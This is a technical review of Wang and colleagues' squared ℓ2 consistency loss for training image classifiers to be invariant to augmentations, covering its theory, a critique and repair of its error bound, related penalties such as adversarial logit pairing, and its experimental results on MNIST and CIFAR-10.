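# Haohan Wang's squared ℓ2 consistency loss for learning invariant representations from augmented data

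## What is the squared ℓ2 consistency loss, and what did it add to earlier methods?

The squared ℓ2 consistency loss penalizes an image classifier during training for giving different outputs for an image and a transformed copy of it, such as the same photograph rotated by 60 degrees. Haohan Wang, Zeyi Huang, Xindi Wu and Eric Xing began the work together at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) started from a theoretical bound on a classifier's error and then ran experiments. In the revised version for the data-mining conference KDD, *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) chose the penalty based on experiments and offered the theory as support. They also renamed it "alignment regularization",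 where "alignment" refers to the two output vectors, not to aligning AI systems with human values.

### Accuracy, worst-case accuracy and invariance

Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples to the training data, with their labels unchanged. The transformation must therefore preserve the correct label. A handwritten 7 turned by 15 degrees is still a 7, but a 6 turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9. A transformation set is the family of transformations that the classifier should withstand. Wang and colleagues worked mainly with rotations by 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, a texture set that removes increasing amounts of fine detail from an image, and a contrast set that dims the image or turns it into its negative. They tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

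For each image, a classifier computes logits, one raw score per class. Softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of (4, 1, 0) become probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the first class is correct here, the loss is about 0.07.

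Clean accuracy is the share of untransformed test images that the classifier gets right. Worst-case accuracy, which the papers call "robustness", is the share of test images that it gets right under every transformation in the set. An invariant model maps an image and all its transformed copies to the same output. Wang and colleagues measure invariance by the largest distance between the model's output distributions under any two transformations in the set.

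A model can have high worst-case accuracy without being invariant, because only the largest logit decides the answer. Suppose a network outputs the logits (10, 0, 0) for an upright image and (1, 0, 0) for its rotated copy, and the first class is correct. The network classifies both images correctly, but its confidence drops from nearly 100% to 58%. In the preprint's contrast experiment on MNIST, Wang and colleagues trained a network on augmented data without a consistency loss. It reached 95.4% worst-case accuracy but scored only 0.38 on their invariance test, where the maximum is 1. Invariance alone isn't enough either, since a network that outputs the same vector for every image is perfectly invariant but useless.

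### The training objective

Write x for an image, x′ for its transformed copy and z for the logits. For one pair, the objective is

loss = cross-entropy + λ · ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

where the last factor is the squared ℓ2 distance, the sum of the squared differences between the two logit vectors, and λ is a weight that the experimenter sets. With λ near zero the penalty does nothing. With λ very large the network drifts towards giving every image the same output. Wang and colleagues tried nine weights between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁴ in the preprint, and eight between 10⁻⁷ and 1 in the KDD paper.

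If the logits are (4, 1, 0) for the original and (2, 2, 1) for the copy, the differences are 2, −1 and −1, so the squared ℓ2 penalty is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, is 4. Training uses the gradient, the rate at which the penalty changes as each logit changes. With respect to the original's logits, the gradient is (4, −2, −2) for squared ℓ2 and (1, −1, −1) for ℓ1. Training steps against the gradient, so either penalty lowers the original's first logit and raises the other two, and does the reverse to the copy.

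The gradient of the squared penalty is largest where the gap is widest, and halving every gap halves the gradient, to (2, −1, −1). The ℓ1 gradient stays at (1, −1, −1) until a gap closes, where it is undefined. Wang and colleagues say they chose squared ℓ2 for this reason, although their theory yields an ℓ1 distance. They also moved the penalty from the softmax probabilities to the logits to get a stronger signal back through the network.

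Two logit vectors can give the same probabilities and still incur a squared ℓ2 penalty. For example, (4, 1, 0) and (5, 2, 1) give identical probabilities, but the penalty on that pair is 3. The network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking the logits, without making the pair any more alike in relative terms. Halving both vectors in the worked example lowers the penalty from 6 to 1.5, while every class keeps its rank. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, made this point algebraically and then measured the effect. They trained networks on adversarial examples, which are images whose pixels have been altered slightly to cause mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the variance of the logits was 8.31 without the pairing penalty and 4.02 with it. Shrinking the logits directly, without pairing, recovered slightly more than half of the penalty's benefit.

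### Which copy to use: RVA and RWA

The objective leaves open which transformed copy to pair with the original. Regularized vertex augmentation (RVA, or RA in the preprint) uses one fixed extreme. Wang and colleagues call the extreme members of a transformation set its vertices; for rotations from 0 to 60 degrees these are the untouched image and the 60 degree rotation. A training step runs as follows:

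1. Take a batch of images and rotate each by 60 degrees.
2. Run both versions through the network to get paired logits.
3. Add the weighted squared ℓ2 distance between the pairs to the cross-entropy.
4. Update the network's weights against the gradient of the sum.

The network isn't trained on the 15, 30 and 45 degree rotations, though the tests include them. The method assumes that aligning the representations at the two extremes will also align those in between. Each image needs about two passes through the network instead of one, so the amount of computation stays in the same order as ordinary training. Someone does have to know which transformations are extreme, which is easy for rotations but less obvious for contrast, where the researchers picked the plain negative of the image but might have picked a dimmed negative.

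Regularized worst-case augmentation (RWA) uses a search in place of that knowledge. At each step, it applies every transformation in the set to the images, finds the one that gives the highest loss under the current weights, and applies the penalty between the original images and those transformed copies. The chosen transformation changes as the network learns. With five rotations, RWA needs five passes before each update, and the computation for the search grows in proportion to the size of the set.

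The search can also select transformations just because they are hard. In the contrast experiment on CIFAR-10, it mostly chose the most strongly dimmed images. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why RWA scored 0.37 for invariance there, compared with 0.54 for RVA.

Without the penalty, the two schemes are called vanilla augmentation (VA) and vanilla worst-case augmentation (VWA). VA trains on the originals together with copies from the fixed vertex, while VWA trains on the copies with the highest loss.

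Neither paper gives the whole objective for the regularized versions as a single formula, and it is unclear whether the cross-entropy term covers the originals, the copies or both. VA trains on both, which suggests that RVA does too, and the error bound for RVA averages the errors at the two vertices. The bound for RWA counts errors on the originals only. The PyPI page for the researchers' software, *AlignReg*, does not resolve the matter. It contains an installation command, a reference to a usage notebook, and a request to contact the researchers for the replication scripts.

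### Earlier penalties on paired outputs

Training a network to give similar outputs for paired inputs was an established idea by 2020. In 2016, Stephan Zheng and coauthors introduced stability training, which keeps a network's output steady when its input changes slightly. In 2017, Christina Heinze-Deml and Nicolai Meinshausen penalized the variance of outputs across versions of the same object. For speech recognition, Davis Liang, Zhiheng Huang and Zachary Lipton (2018) penalized the ℓ2 distance and the cosine dissimilarity between a network's internal representations of paired inputs, to teach it to ignore noise.

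*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) had already used the exact penalty that Wang and colleagues recommend, squared ℓ2 on logits. It trained on clean images and adversarial copies, and its objective was the cross-entropy on both plus a weighted average L2 loss between paired logits. Kannan and colleagues argued that ordinary adversarial training trains the network to give an image and its altered copy the same label, but not to treat the two as more alike than two different images of the same class. The same argument applies to rotations. Replacing the adversarial copy with the worst rotation gives RWA, apart from the open question about cross-entropy.

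Other groups used different distance measures. TRADES, published in 2019 by Hongyang Zhang and coauthors, including Eric Xing, uses the KL divergence between softmax outputs, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. AugMix, published in 2020 by Dan Hendrycks and coauthors, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL, to compare three distributions, one for the original image and two for augmented copies.

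The closest precursor is *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, by Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019). They trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees either way combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels, and compared several penalties under one framework. One penalty is the squared ℓ2 distance between the logits of the original image and those of the transformed copy with the highest classification loss. This is the same as RWA except in how the worst copy is found. There were too many combinations to try at every training step, so they drew ten at random per image and kept the worst. The table gives their worst-case accuracies, averaged over five runs, for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In every row, the cross-entropy includes the transformed images.

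| Penalty | How the copy is chosen | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | highest classification loss | 90.35% | 71.17% |
| Squared ℓ2 (nearly RWA) | highest classification loss | 92.04% | 75.90% |
| Squared ℓ2 | largest ℓ2 distance | 92.55% | 77.06% |
| KL divergence | largest KL divergence | 92.71% | 77.47% |

Any of the penalties helps a good deal, and the differences among them are much smaller than the gain over having none. KL divergence generally did best. In the fairest comparison, Yang and colleagues chose copies the same way for both penalties, replacing the ten random draws with a gradient-based search for the highest classification loss. KL then reached 78.93% on CIFAR-10 and squared ℓ2 reached 77.72%, with standard errors of 0.23 and 0.35 points. On SVHN both reached 92.42%. These figures are probably somewhat too high for every penalty, because the researchers chose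 λ by its worst-case accuracy on the test set.

Yang and colleagues suggested that KL may do better because it bounds the squared ℓ2 distance between probability vectors from above and so constrains the network more. This explanation does not quite fit their set-up, and why KL did better is still an open question. Their squared ℓ2 penalty acts on logits, where KL is not an upper bound. For example, the logits (4, 1, 0) and (5, 2, 1) have a KL divergence of zero but a squared ℓ2 distance of 3.

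Their experiments also suggest how much the missing detail about cross-entropy matters. For the penalty nearest to RWA, with ten random draws, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.4% when the cross-entropy covered only the originals, 75.9% when it covered only the copies, and 75.9% when it covered both. Clean accuracy varied more, at 88.8%, 90.1% and 91.1% respectively. A correct reimplementation of RWA from the papers could therefore differ from the reported clean accuracy by a couple of points.

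Both the penalty and the worst-case search existed before 2020. Wang and colleagues added a side-by-side comparison of six distances (ℓ1, squared ℓ2, cosine similarity, KL divergence, the Wasserstein-1 distance and a trained discriminator), a test that scores invariance separately from accuracy, and a bound on worst-case error that includes the distance between paired outputs. They name the work of Yang and colleagues as the most relevant earlier work. It also proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss is invariant. Wang and colleagues' bound concerns training on a finite sample.

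Like the other methods, the penalty is also unsuitable when a transformation changes the correct answer, because the two outputs should then differ. *Robustness Through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2023) addresses such cases, including a dialogue system whose correct output changes when someone swaps a name in the text. Its method encourages consistency in the loss instead of in the representation.

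### What became of adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing, which uses the same squared ℓ2 penalty, has a poor reputation because its reported robustness did not hold up. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against attackers with full knowledge of the network, up from a previous best of 1.5%. Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a network trained with the method and cut its accuracy to 0.6%, as described in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*.

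Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, examined why the first evaluation had gone wrong. The standard attack changes the pixels step by step in whatever direction raises the loss. Logit pairing can create many local peaks in the loss around an image, and the attack stops at one of them even though an image that fools the model exists elsewhere. Using more steps, larger steps and many random starting points, the researchers cut the accuracy of another released model, for a smaller version of ImageNet, from 31.8% to 3.6%.

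Some of the gain from logit pairing remained on smaller datasets. Under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and altered images reached 10.5% accuracy with logit pairing and 7.3% without it, though they could not rule out that the distorted loss surface still explained the difference. Summers and Dinneen also found that gains on small datasets held up, even against attacks of 1,000 steps.

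The failure came from incomplete search, so it does not carry over directly to rotations. An attacker who may change every pixel of an image slightly has too many options to try them all, so any attack gives only an upper bound on accuracy, which a better attack might lower. With five rotations, the tester can try all five and count the errors. This requires no gradients, so a distorted loss surface cannot affect the result.

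Yang and colleagues encountered both situations with a single model. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained with the squared ℓ2 penalty, had 88.2% accuracy under a gradient-based search over rotations and shifts, but only 77.7% under a grid of 775 combinations. The gradient-based search alone would have overstated the network's accuracy by about ten points. The gaps between the grid's points seem to matter little, since increasing the grid from 775 to 7,500 combinations on a similar network lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 74.6%.

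Worst-case accuracy on the test images is exact only for the five rotations that Wang and colleagues use. It does not cover other rotations, such as 37 degrees or 30 degrees in the opposite direction, or changes to individual pixels.

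## What does the theory prove, and does it favour squared ℓ2?

Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on a classifier's worst-case error on new images. One term in the bound is the distance between the model's outputs for an original image and its transformed copy, which is why they penalize that distance. The printed proof relies on a condition that no softmax classifier can meet. A repaired proof is short and needs fewer assumptions, but it supports several distances and does not favour squared ℓ2.

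### The six assumptions

In the KDD paper, Wang and colleagues label their assumptions A1 to A6:

- A1, dependence-preservation: a transformation never changes an image's correct label, and transformed copies of independent images remain independent.
- A2, efficiency: the model's output for a transformed copy is closer, in ℓ1 distance, to its output for that copy's own original than to its output for any other image.
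- A3, vertices: the set has two extreme transformations, and no other two put the model's output distributions further apart.
- A4: the usual conditions for a generalization bound hold, such as independent samples from one distribution.
- A5: the transformed distribution on which the model does worst in training is also the one on which it does worst in the whole population.
- A6: if a transformation changes the model's prediction, the correct class's probability must drop by a factor of at least e (about 2.72). That probability must also be at least 1 under every transformation.

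### The bound and its proof

The Wasserstein-1 distance measures how far apart two distributions are. If each distribution is a pile of earth, it is the least work, measured as mass times distance moved, needed to turn one pile into the other. For two sets of n equally weighted points, some one-to-one matching always achieves this minimum, as Gabriel Peyré and Marco Cuturi show in their textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018). The Wasserstein-1 distance is then the smallest average gap between matched points over all one-to-one matchings.

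Suppose a two-class network outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) for two images, and (0.3, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2) for their rotated copies. Matching each image with its own copy gives an average ℓ1 gap of 1.2. Matching each with the other's copy gives 0.2, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.2, even though rotation reverses the network's prediction on both images.

A2 rules out this kind of swap, because if every copy lies nearest to its own original, no other matching can have a smaller total distance. The Wasserstein-1 distance therefore equals the total ℓ1 distance over the true pairs, which is much easier to compute (Proposition A.2).

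Write f(x) for the softmax output and x′ for the copy with the lowest correct-class probability. Under every assumption except A3, Theorem 5.1 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-case error ≤ training error on originals + Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖₁ + φ

where φ allows for the finite training sample. With |Θ| possible models and n images, φ = √((ln|Θ| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n). The proof has five steps:

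1. A1, A4 and A5 allow Wang and colleagues to replace the worst-case error on new images with the worst-case error on the training images plus φ.
2. They split the worst-case training error into the error on the originals and the extra errors that transformations cause.
3. By the first part of A6, each extra error raises the cross-entropy by at least 1, since dividing p by e adds 1 to −ln p. The rate of extra errors is therefore at most the average rise in cross-entropy.
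4. By the second part of A6, −ln p is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than p does. They conclude that the average rise is at most the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of outputs.
5. Proposition A.2 turns that distance into the paired ℓ1 distance.

Lemma 5.2 adds A3 to cover RVA, which trains only on the two extreme transformations, or vertices. The lemma's bound is the average of the training errors at the vertices, plus the summed ℓ1 distance between the outputs at the vertices, plus φ. The lemma also assumes that some transformation in the set has exactly that average error. It has a gap because A3 compares transformations that apply to every image alike, whereas the worst case may rotate one image by 30 degrees and the next by 45.

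### Do the assumptions hold?

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues checked A2 on 1,000 MNIST training images and their 60-degree rotations. In a harder test, half of the 1,000 images were 15-degree rotations of the other half, so every image closely resembled another. They also compared the paired distance with an estimate of the Wasserstein-1 distance; a ratio of 1 between the two means Proposition A.2 holds.

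| Training | A2 holds | Paired ÷ Wasserstein | A2 holds, harder test | Paired ÷ Wasserstein, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5% | 1.43 | 0.1% | 1.78 |
| Augmentation | 15.2% | 1.11 | 2.1% | 1.34 |
| Augmentation and consistency loss | 99.9% | 1.00 | 71.1% | 1.02 |

With 1,000 images, chance alone would give about 0.1%. So A2 holds largely because of the training it is meant to justify. The bound concerns the finished model, and training may make an assumption true, so this circularity isn't fatal. But the theorem can't be used to explain why the penalty would beat plain augmentation, since it doesn't apply to most models trained with plain augmentation.

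The check has two other weaknesses. The paired distance in the plain model averages about 218 per image, but two probability vectors can differ by at most 2 in ℓ1 distance. Wang and colleagues therefore probably measured some other output, perhaps the logits, although the theorem is about softmax probabilities. They also estimated the Wasserstein-1 distance greedily, by matching each point to its nearest unused neighbour, because they considered the exact value too hard to compute. Standard matching algorithms can compute it in time proportional to n³, which is manageable for 1,000 points. Greedy matching can overestimate the distance, so the true ratios may be higher than those in the table.

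Wang and his coauthors offer only indirect evidence for A3, which is that RVA had higher worst-case accuracy than VWA in four of six experiments. This comparison doesn't test A3, which is about distances between output distributions, and the two methods also differ in whether they use the penalty. Training on the vertices may work against A3, since it pulls together the outputs that are supposed to be furthest apart. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with RVA in the preprint had 84.9% accuracy on upright images and 82.8% at 60 degrees, but only 74.6% at 30 degrees, so the middle of the range seems to have become the hardest part.

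Wang and colleagues concede that A5 "appears very strong" and defend it by pointing to the success of adversarial training. The KDD paper leaves out the preprint's checks of A2 and A6.

Wang and colleagues report that over 74% of samples satisfied A6 in a plain model. That figure can only refer to the first part, because the second part requires a probability of at least 1. Softmax gives every class a probability above zero, as Nair (2025) points out in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, so no class ever reaches 1. The proof needs the condition because the slope of −ln p is −1/p, which is no steeper than 1 only where p ≥ 1. At p = 0.1 the slope is ten times too steep. If every correct-class probability did equal 1, the gaps would all be zero, and so would the penalty.

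### A repaired bound

The theorem can be repaired with an argument that is in neither paper. Keep the first part of A6, and suppose that the correct class's probability is at least c under every transformation, for some c above zero. Write p for this probability on the original and p′ for its lowest value on any copy. Then

ln p − ln p′ ≤ (p − p′) / c ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / c

and averaging over the n training images gives

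worst-case error ≤ training error on originals + (1/c) · (1/n) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖₁ + φ.

Because this compares each image with its own copy, it needs neither the Wasserstein distance nor A2. It also avoids a problem in step 4. The theorem that relates Wasserstein-1 distance to Lipschitz functions applies to one function at a time, but cross-entropy is a different function of the output for each label. In the two-image example, if the network classifies both originals correctly, its error rises from 0 to 100% while the Wasserstein-1 distance is only 0.2.

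The bound is loose when c is small, because it divides the average gap by c. If c is 0.1, an average gap of 0.01 adds ten percentage points to the bound. A single training image on which the network is confidently wrong can make c tiny and the bound useless.

The repaired bound uses an average where the printed theorem uses a sum, because error rates and the Wasserstein-1 distance between samples are both averages. With 50,000 images and an average gap of 0.01, the printed sum is 500, which is useless as a bound on an error rate, which can't exceed 1.

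A5 is unnecessary too, at least for a finite set of models. Whether a model fails on an image under at least one transformation is a yes-or-no outcome, and these outcomes are independent if the images are. The standard inequality behind φ therefore applies to them and gives the same φ.

The bound is still not numerically useful for neural networks. A small network with 60,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power 1,920,000 possible models. If it is trained on MNIST's 60,000 images, φ is about 3.3, which alone puts the bound above 100%.

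The bound also does not show that the penalty improves on worst-case training without it. When a network misclassifies an image, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, about 0.69. The worst-case training error is therefore at most the average worst-case cross-entropy divided by ln 2. VWA minimizes that cross-entropy directly, and this guarantee needs neither A2 nor A6. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues also derive a bound for worst-case augmentation without the penalty. They decline to rank methods by their bounds, because a smaller upper bound doesn't necessarily mean a smaller error.

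### From ℓ1 on probabilities to squared ℓ2 on logits

The theorem uses ℓ1 distance on softmax outputs, while the recommended loss uses squared ℓ2 on logits. Wang and colleagues attribute this mismatch mainly to the awkward gradient of ℓ1. The kink in ℓ1 at zero probably doesn't fully explain the choice, since the widely used ReLU has a similar kink and trains well. Softmax may matter more, because a penalty on probabilities barely changes a network that is already confident. A class's probability p changes with its own logit at the rate p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

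The two distances are nevertheless related, although neither paper derives the link. With k classes, the ℓ1 length of a vector is at most √k times its ℓ2 length. Nair proved that the distance between two softmax outputs is at most half the distance between their logits. An average is also never larger than the corresponding root mean square. Together these give

average ℓ1 gap in probabilities ≤ (√k / 2) · √(average squared ℓ2 gap in logits).

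For ten classes the factor is about 1.58, so driving the squared ℓ2 penalty to zero also drives the ℓ1 term in the bound to zero.

KL divergence does the same job. By Pinsker's inequality, the ℓ1 gap between two distributions is at most √(2 · KL). Nair's result also implies that the KL divergence is at most a quarter of the squared ℓ2 gap in logits, because softmax is the gradient of the function that normalizes it. For any single pair, then,

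ℓ1 gap ≤ √(2 · KL) ≤ √(½ · squared ℓ2 gap in logits).

For the logits (4, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1), the three quantities are 1.03, 1.10 and 1.73. With this argument, KL always gives a guarantee at least as tight as squared ℓ2 does. Squared ℓ2 ranks last of the three on tightness, but tightness doesn't measure how easily a network trains on each penalty.

Squared ℓ2 on logits also has a more direct justification, again not in the papers. The margin, M, is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. To change a correct prediction, a transformation must reduce the margin to zero. The smallest squared ℓ2 change that does this is M²/2, which comes from lowering the correct logit by M/2 and raising the other by M/2. With logits of (4, 1, 0) and the first class correct, the margin is 3, so the prediction cannot change while the squared ℓ2 distance between the original and transformed logits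 is below 4.5. A similar argument works for ℓ1 on logits, where the threshold is M.

A prediction's robustness depends on the gap relative to the margin, but the penalty acts only on the gap. Scaling down the logits lowers the penalty and the safe threshold by the same factor, so the prediction stays exactly as fragile. Only the cross-entropy term increases the margins.

Squared ℓ2 also penalizes adding the same constant to all the copy's logits, which the bound gives no reason to do. Subtracting each logit vector's mean before comparing the two vectors would remove this penalty.

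### Why a penalty might beat plain augmentation

*A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk and Its Further Understanding* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the comparison that Theorem 5.1 leaves open. Plain augmentation already contains a consistency term. The paper splits the expected cross-entropy on transformed images into the cross-entropy on the originals plus the average of ln(p/p′), where p′ is now the correct class's probability on whichever copy the augmentation draws. Step 3 of Wang and colleagues' proof uses the same log-ratio for the worst copy. Unlike the squared ℓ2 penalty, this term involves only the correct class, and it goes down when the network gives that class a higher probability on the copy than on the original. Yang, Deng and colleagues argue that the term can hurt early in training by suppressing useful features along with useless ones,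 and they report lower error rates when they reduce its weight at that stage.

The clearest case for an explicit penalty comes from Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*. They compare two ways of using the same transformed copies in linear regression: adding them to the training data with their labels, or requiring the model to give each copy the same output as its original. With N observations, d variables and noise variance σ², suppose the transformations move the data in d_aug independent directions without changing the right answer. The expected excess error is then

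- (d − d_aug) · σ² / N with the consistency requirement, and
- (d − d_aug + d′) · σ² / N with augmented data, where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug.

With 30 variables, 50 observations, a noise variance of 1 and 25 directions moved, the first is 0.1 and the second is between 0.1 and 0.6.

Exact consistency stops the model from using any direction that the transformation changes, while augmentation alone may only shrink that direction's influence. Suppose a transformation doubles a single irrelevant variable. A linear model gives the same output for x and 2x only if the variable's coefficient is zero. Least squares on the originals and the doubled copies instead keeps 60% of the coefficient it would have fitted to noise on the originals alone. If the transformation flips the variable's sign, the two copies cancel and the coefficient is zero with or without the penalty.

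The consistency method also has an advantage over augmentation when transformations slightly change the correct label. With the best penalty weight, its excess error goes to zero as the data grow, while augmentation remains biased because it trains on wrong labels. This result assumes that only the original examples are labelled, so it would apply to RVA and RWA only if their cross-entropy leaves out the augmented copies. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether it does.

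This theory doesn't favour any distance either. When the outputs must match exactly, every distance imposes the same requirement. The analysis of slightly wrong labels uses squared ℓ2 but doesn't compare it with other distances.

Yang, Dong and colleagues also tested the prediction on 10,000 labelled images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With seven transformed copies per image, the consistency penalty reached 70.56% clean accuracy and augmentation reached 69.40%. With one copy per image, the gap was wider, at 70.06% against 67.92%, as the theory would suggest. When they applied ten random transformations in a row to each image, augmentation did better, with 69.66% against 68.95% for the penalty. They think so many transformations changed what some images showed, so the penalty was enforcing agreement between pictures that no longer had the same label.

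## Does squared ℓ2 work better than other distances?

In the KDD paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, squared ℓ2 had the highest worst-case accuracy of six penalties under all three kinds of transformation. But it led ℓ1 by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and on MNIST it never came first. The experiments reasonably support penalizing the distance between paired logits, but only weakly support choosing squared ℓ2 over ℓ1.

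### The 2022 experiment

Wang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on MNIST and ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. For each of the texture, rotation and contrast sets, they trained on the two vertices and tested on every transformation in the set. They compared plain augmentation (VA) with penalties on the logits based on each of the six distances. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two logit vectors and ignores their lengths. A second network estimates the Wasserstein-1 distance during training. The discriminator is a one-layer classifier that learns to tell the originals' logits from the copies', while the main network learns to make them indistinguishable.

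Wang and colleagues ran every experiment with three random seeds. For each penalty, they tried eight weights and reported the one with the highest worst-case accuracy, then compared methods on that same accuracy. They mention no separate validation set. Each penalty therefore had eight chances to do well while VA had one, so the gains over VA are probably somewhat too large.

The choice of weights may also favour some penalties over others, because the largest weight was 1. Cosine similarity never exceeds 1, while squared ℓ2 distance has no upper limit, so a weight of 1 could be enough for squared ℓ2 and too little for cosine.

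### The invariance test

Alex Hernández-García, Peter König and Tim Kietzmann had reported in *Learning robust visual representations* (2019) that the internal activations of trained image classifiers are not robust to common augmentation transformations. Wang and colleagues cite that work and propose a test that scores invariance separately from accuracy:

1. Take the test images of one class, such as the 7s, and apply all t transformations to each. The untouched image counts as one of the t copies.
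2. For each copy, find the t copies in this pool whose outputs are nearest in ℓ1 distance. The copy itself has to count as one of them, or no score could reach 1.
3. Score the copy by the share of those t neighbours that come from the same image.
4. Average over all copies, then over all classes.

Suppose two images of a 7, A and B, are each rotated in two ways, and the network outputs a single number for each copy. If A's copies get 0 and 1 and B's get 5 and 6, each copy's two nearest neighbours are itself and the other copy of the same image, so the score is 1. If A's copies get 0 and 3 and B's get 1 and 4, each copy's two nearest neighbours are itself and a copy of the other image, so the score is 0.5, the minimum for two transformations. The minimum is 0.2 for five rotations and about 0.17 for the six contrast settings.

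Shrinking all of a network's logits by the same factor lowers the squared ℓ2 penalty but can't raise its test score, because the test depends only on which outputs are nearest.

But the test compares copies of one image with other images of the same class, so it can penalize a network for being too invariant. A network that gave every 7 exactly the same output would fully meet the definition of invariance. Because all distances in the pool would be zero, the choice of neighbours would be arbitrary, and the score could fall to around the minimum. Classification doesn't require telling one 7 from another, so a low score is not always a fault.

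A perfect invariance score doesn't guarantee stable predictions either. On CIFAR-10 texture, the squared ℓ2 network scored 1.00, but its accuracy was 82.0% on clean images and 79.4% in the worst case, so it classified 2.6% of the test images correctly when untouched and wrongly under at least one transformation.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Each cell gives clean accuracy, worst-case accuracy and invariance score on CIFAR-10, averaged over the three seeds.

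| Training | Texture | Rotation | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 88.5 / 38.3 / 0.45 | 88.5 / 15.3 / 0.47 | 88.5 / 54.5 / 0.53 |
| VA | 86.3 / 76.5 / 0.94 | 81.1 / 49.0 / 0.55 | 85.2 / 77.7 / 0.68 |
| ℓ1 | 82.8 / 79.1 / 1.00 | 80.3 / 50.7 / 0.41 | 88.8 / 83.1 / 0.70 |
| Squared ℓ2 | 82.0 / 79.4 / 1.00 | 78.1 / 51.1 / 0.55 | 86.9 / 83.4 / 0.71 |
| Cosine | 86.8 / 76.8 / 0.94 | 80.7 / 47.0 / 0.56 | 89.6 / 80.7 / 0.54 |
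| KL | 84.6 / 75.6 / 0.97 | 80.4 / 46.6 / 0.56 | 83.4 / 79.5 / 0.73 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 86.8 / 76.8 / 0.93 | 87.5 / 49.4 / 0.56 | 87.2 / 82.8 / 0.75 |
| Discriminator | 86.5 / 77.3 / 0.95 | 83.7 / 47.7 / 0.55 | 89.7 / 80.8 / 0.67 |

Most of the improvement in worst-case accuracy comes from augmentation. On rotation, augmentation raises it from 15.3% to 49.0%, and the squared ℓ2 penalty adds another 2.1 points. The penalty adds 2.9 points on texture and 5.7 on contrast. The penalty's gains are all larger than the spread across seeds, which was at most 1.1 points with or without it.

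Squared ℓ2's lead over ℓ1 is smaller than the spread across seeds on rotation and contrast. On rotation, the lead is 0.4 points, while the spread was 1.0 for squared ℓ2 and 2.6 for ℓ1. On contrast, the lead is 0.3 points, with spreads of 1.1 and 1.3. The 0.3-point lead on texture might be real, since the spreads there were only 0.1 and 0.2.

On MNIST, cosine similarity had the highest worst-case accuracy for texture (99.1%, against 99.0% for squared ℓ2) and contrast (97.9% against 97.4%), and ℓ1 had the highest for rotation (95.2% against 95.1%). Squared ℓ2 matched VA on texture and beat it by 1.5 points on rotation and 2.0 on contrast. Wang and colleagues call squared ℓ2 only "marginally better" than ℓ1 on MNIST, which seems to overstate its advantage.

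On CIFAR-10 rotation, cosine similarity reached 47.0% and VA reached 49.0%, with spreads of 0.6 and 0.4. This gap is hard to reconcile with the weight search. The smallest of the eight weights, 10⁻⁷, makes any of these penalties negligible, so the best weight shouldn't do much worse than VA. Perhaps the runs differed in something besides the penalty, such as whether the cross-entropy covered the transformed copies. If so, the gains over VA don't measure the effect of the penalty alone.

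### The cost in clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10 texture, squared ℓ2 had 82.0% clean accuracy, compared with 86.3% for VA and 88.5% for no augmentation. Adding the penalty to VA raised worst-case accuracy by 2.9 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.3. On rotation, it raised worst-case accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.0. Squared ℓ2 had the lowest clean accuracy of any method in both experiments. On contrast, its clean accuracy was 1.7 points above VA's, but VA's results there had a spread of 4.5 points. There was no such loss on MNIST, where clean accuracy was above 99% throughout.

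Some of this loss comes from Wang and colleagues choosing the weight by worst-case accuracy, which favours a strong penalty. A smaller weight might have led to a smaller drop. They advise readers to weigh all three measures together rather than look only for the highest number in each row. By that standard, squared ℓ2 isn't the obvious choice for CIFAR-10 rotation. Wasserstein-1's worst-case accuracy was 1.7 points lower than squared ℓ2's, but its clean accuracy was 9.4 points higher and its invariance score was about the same.

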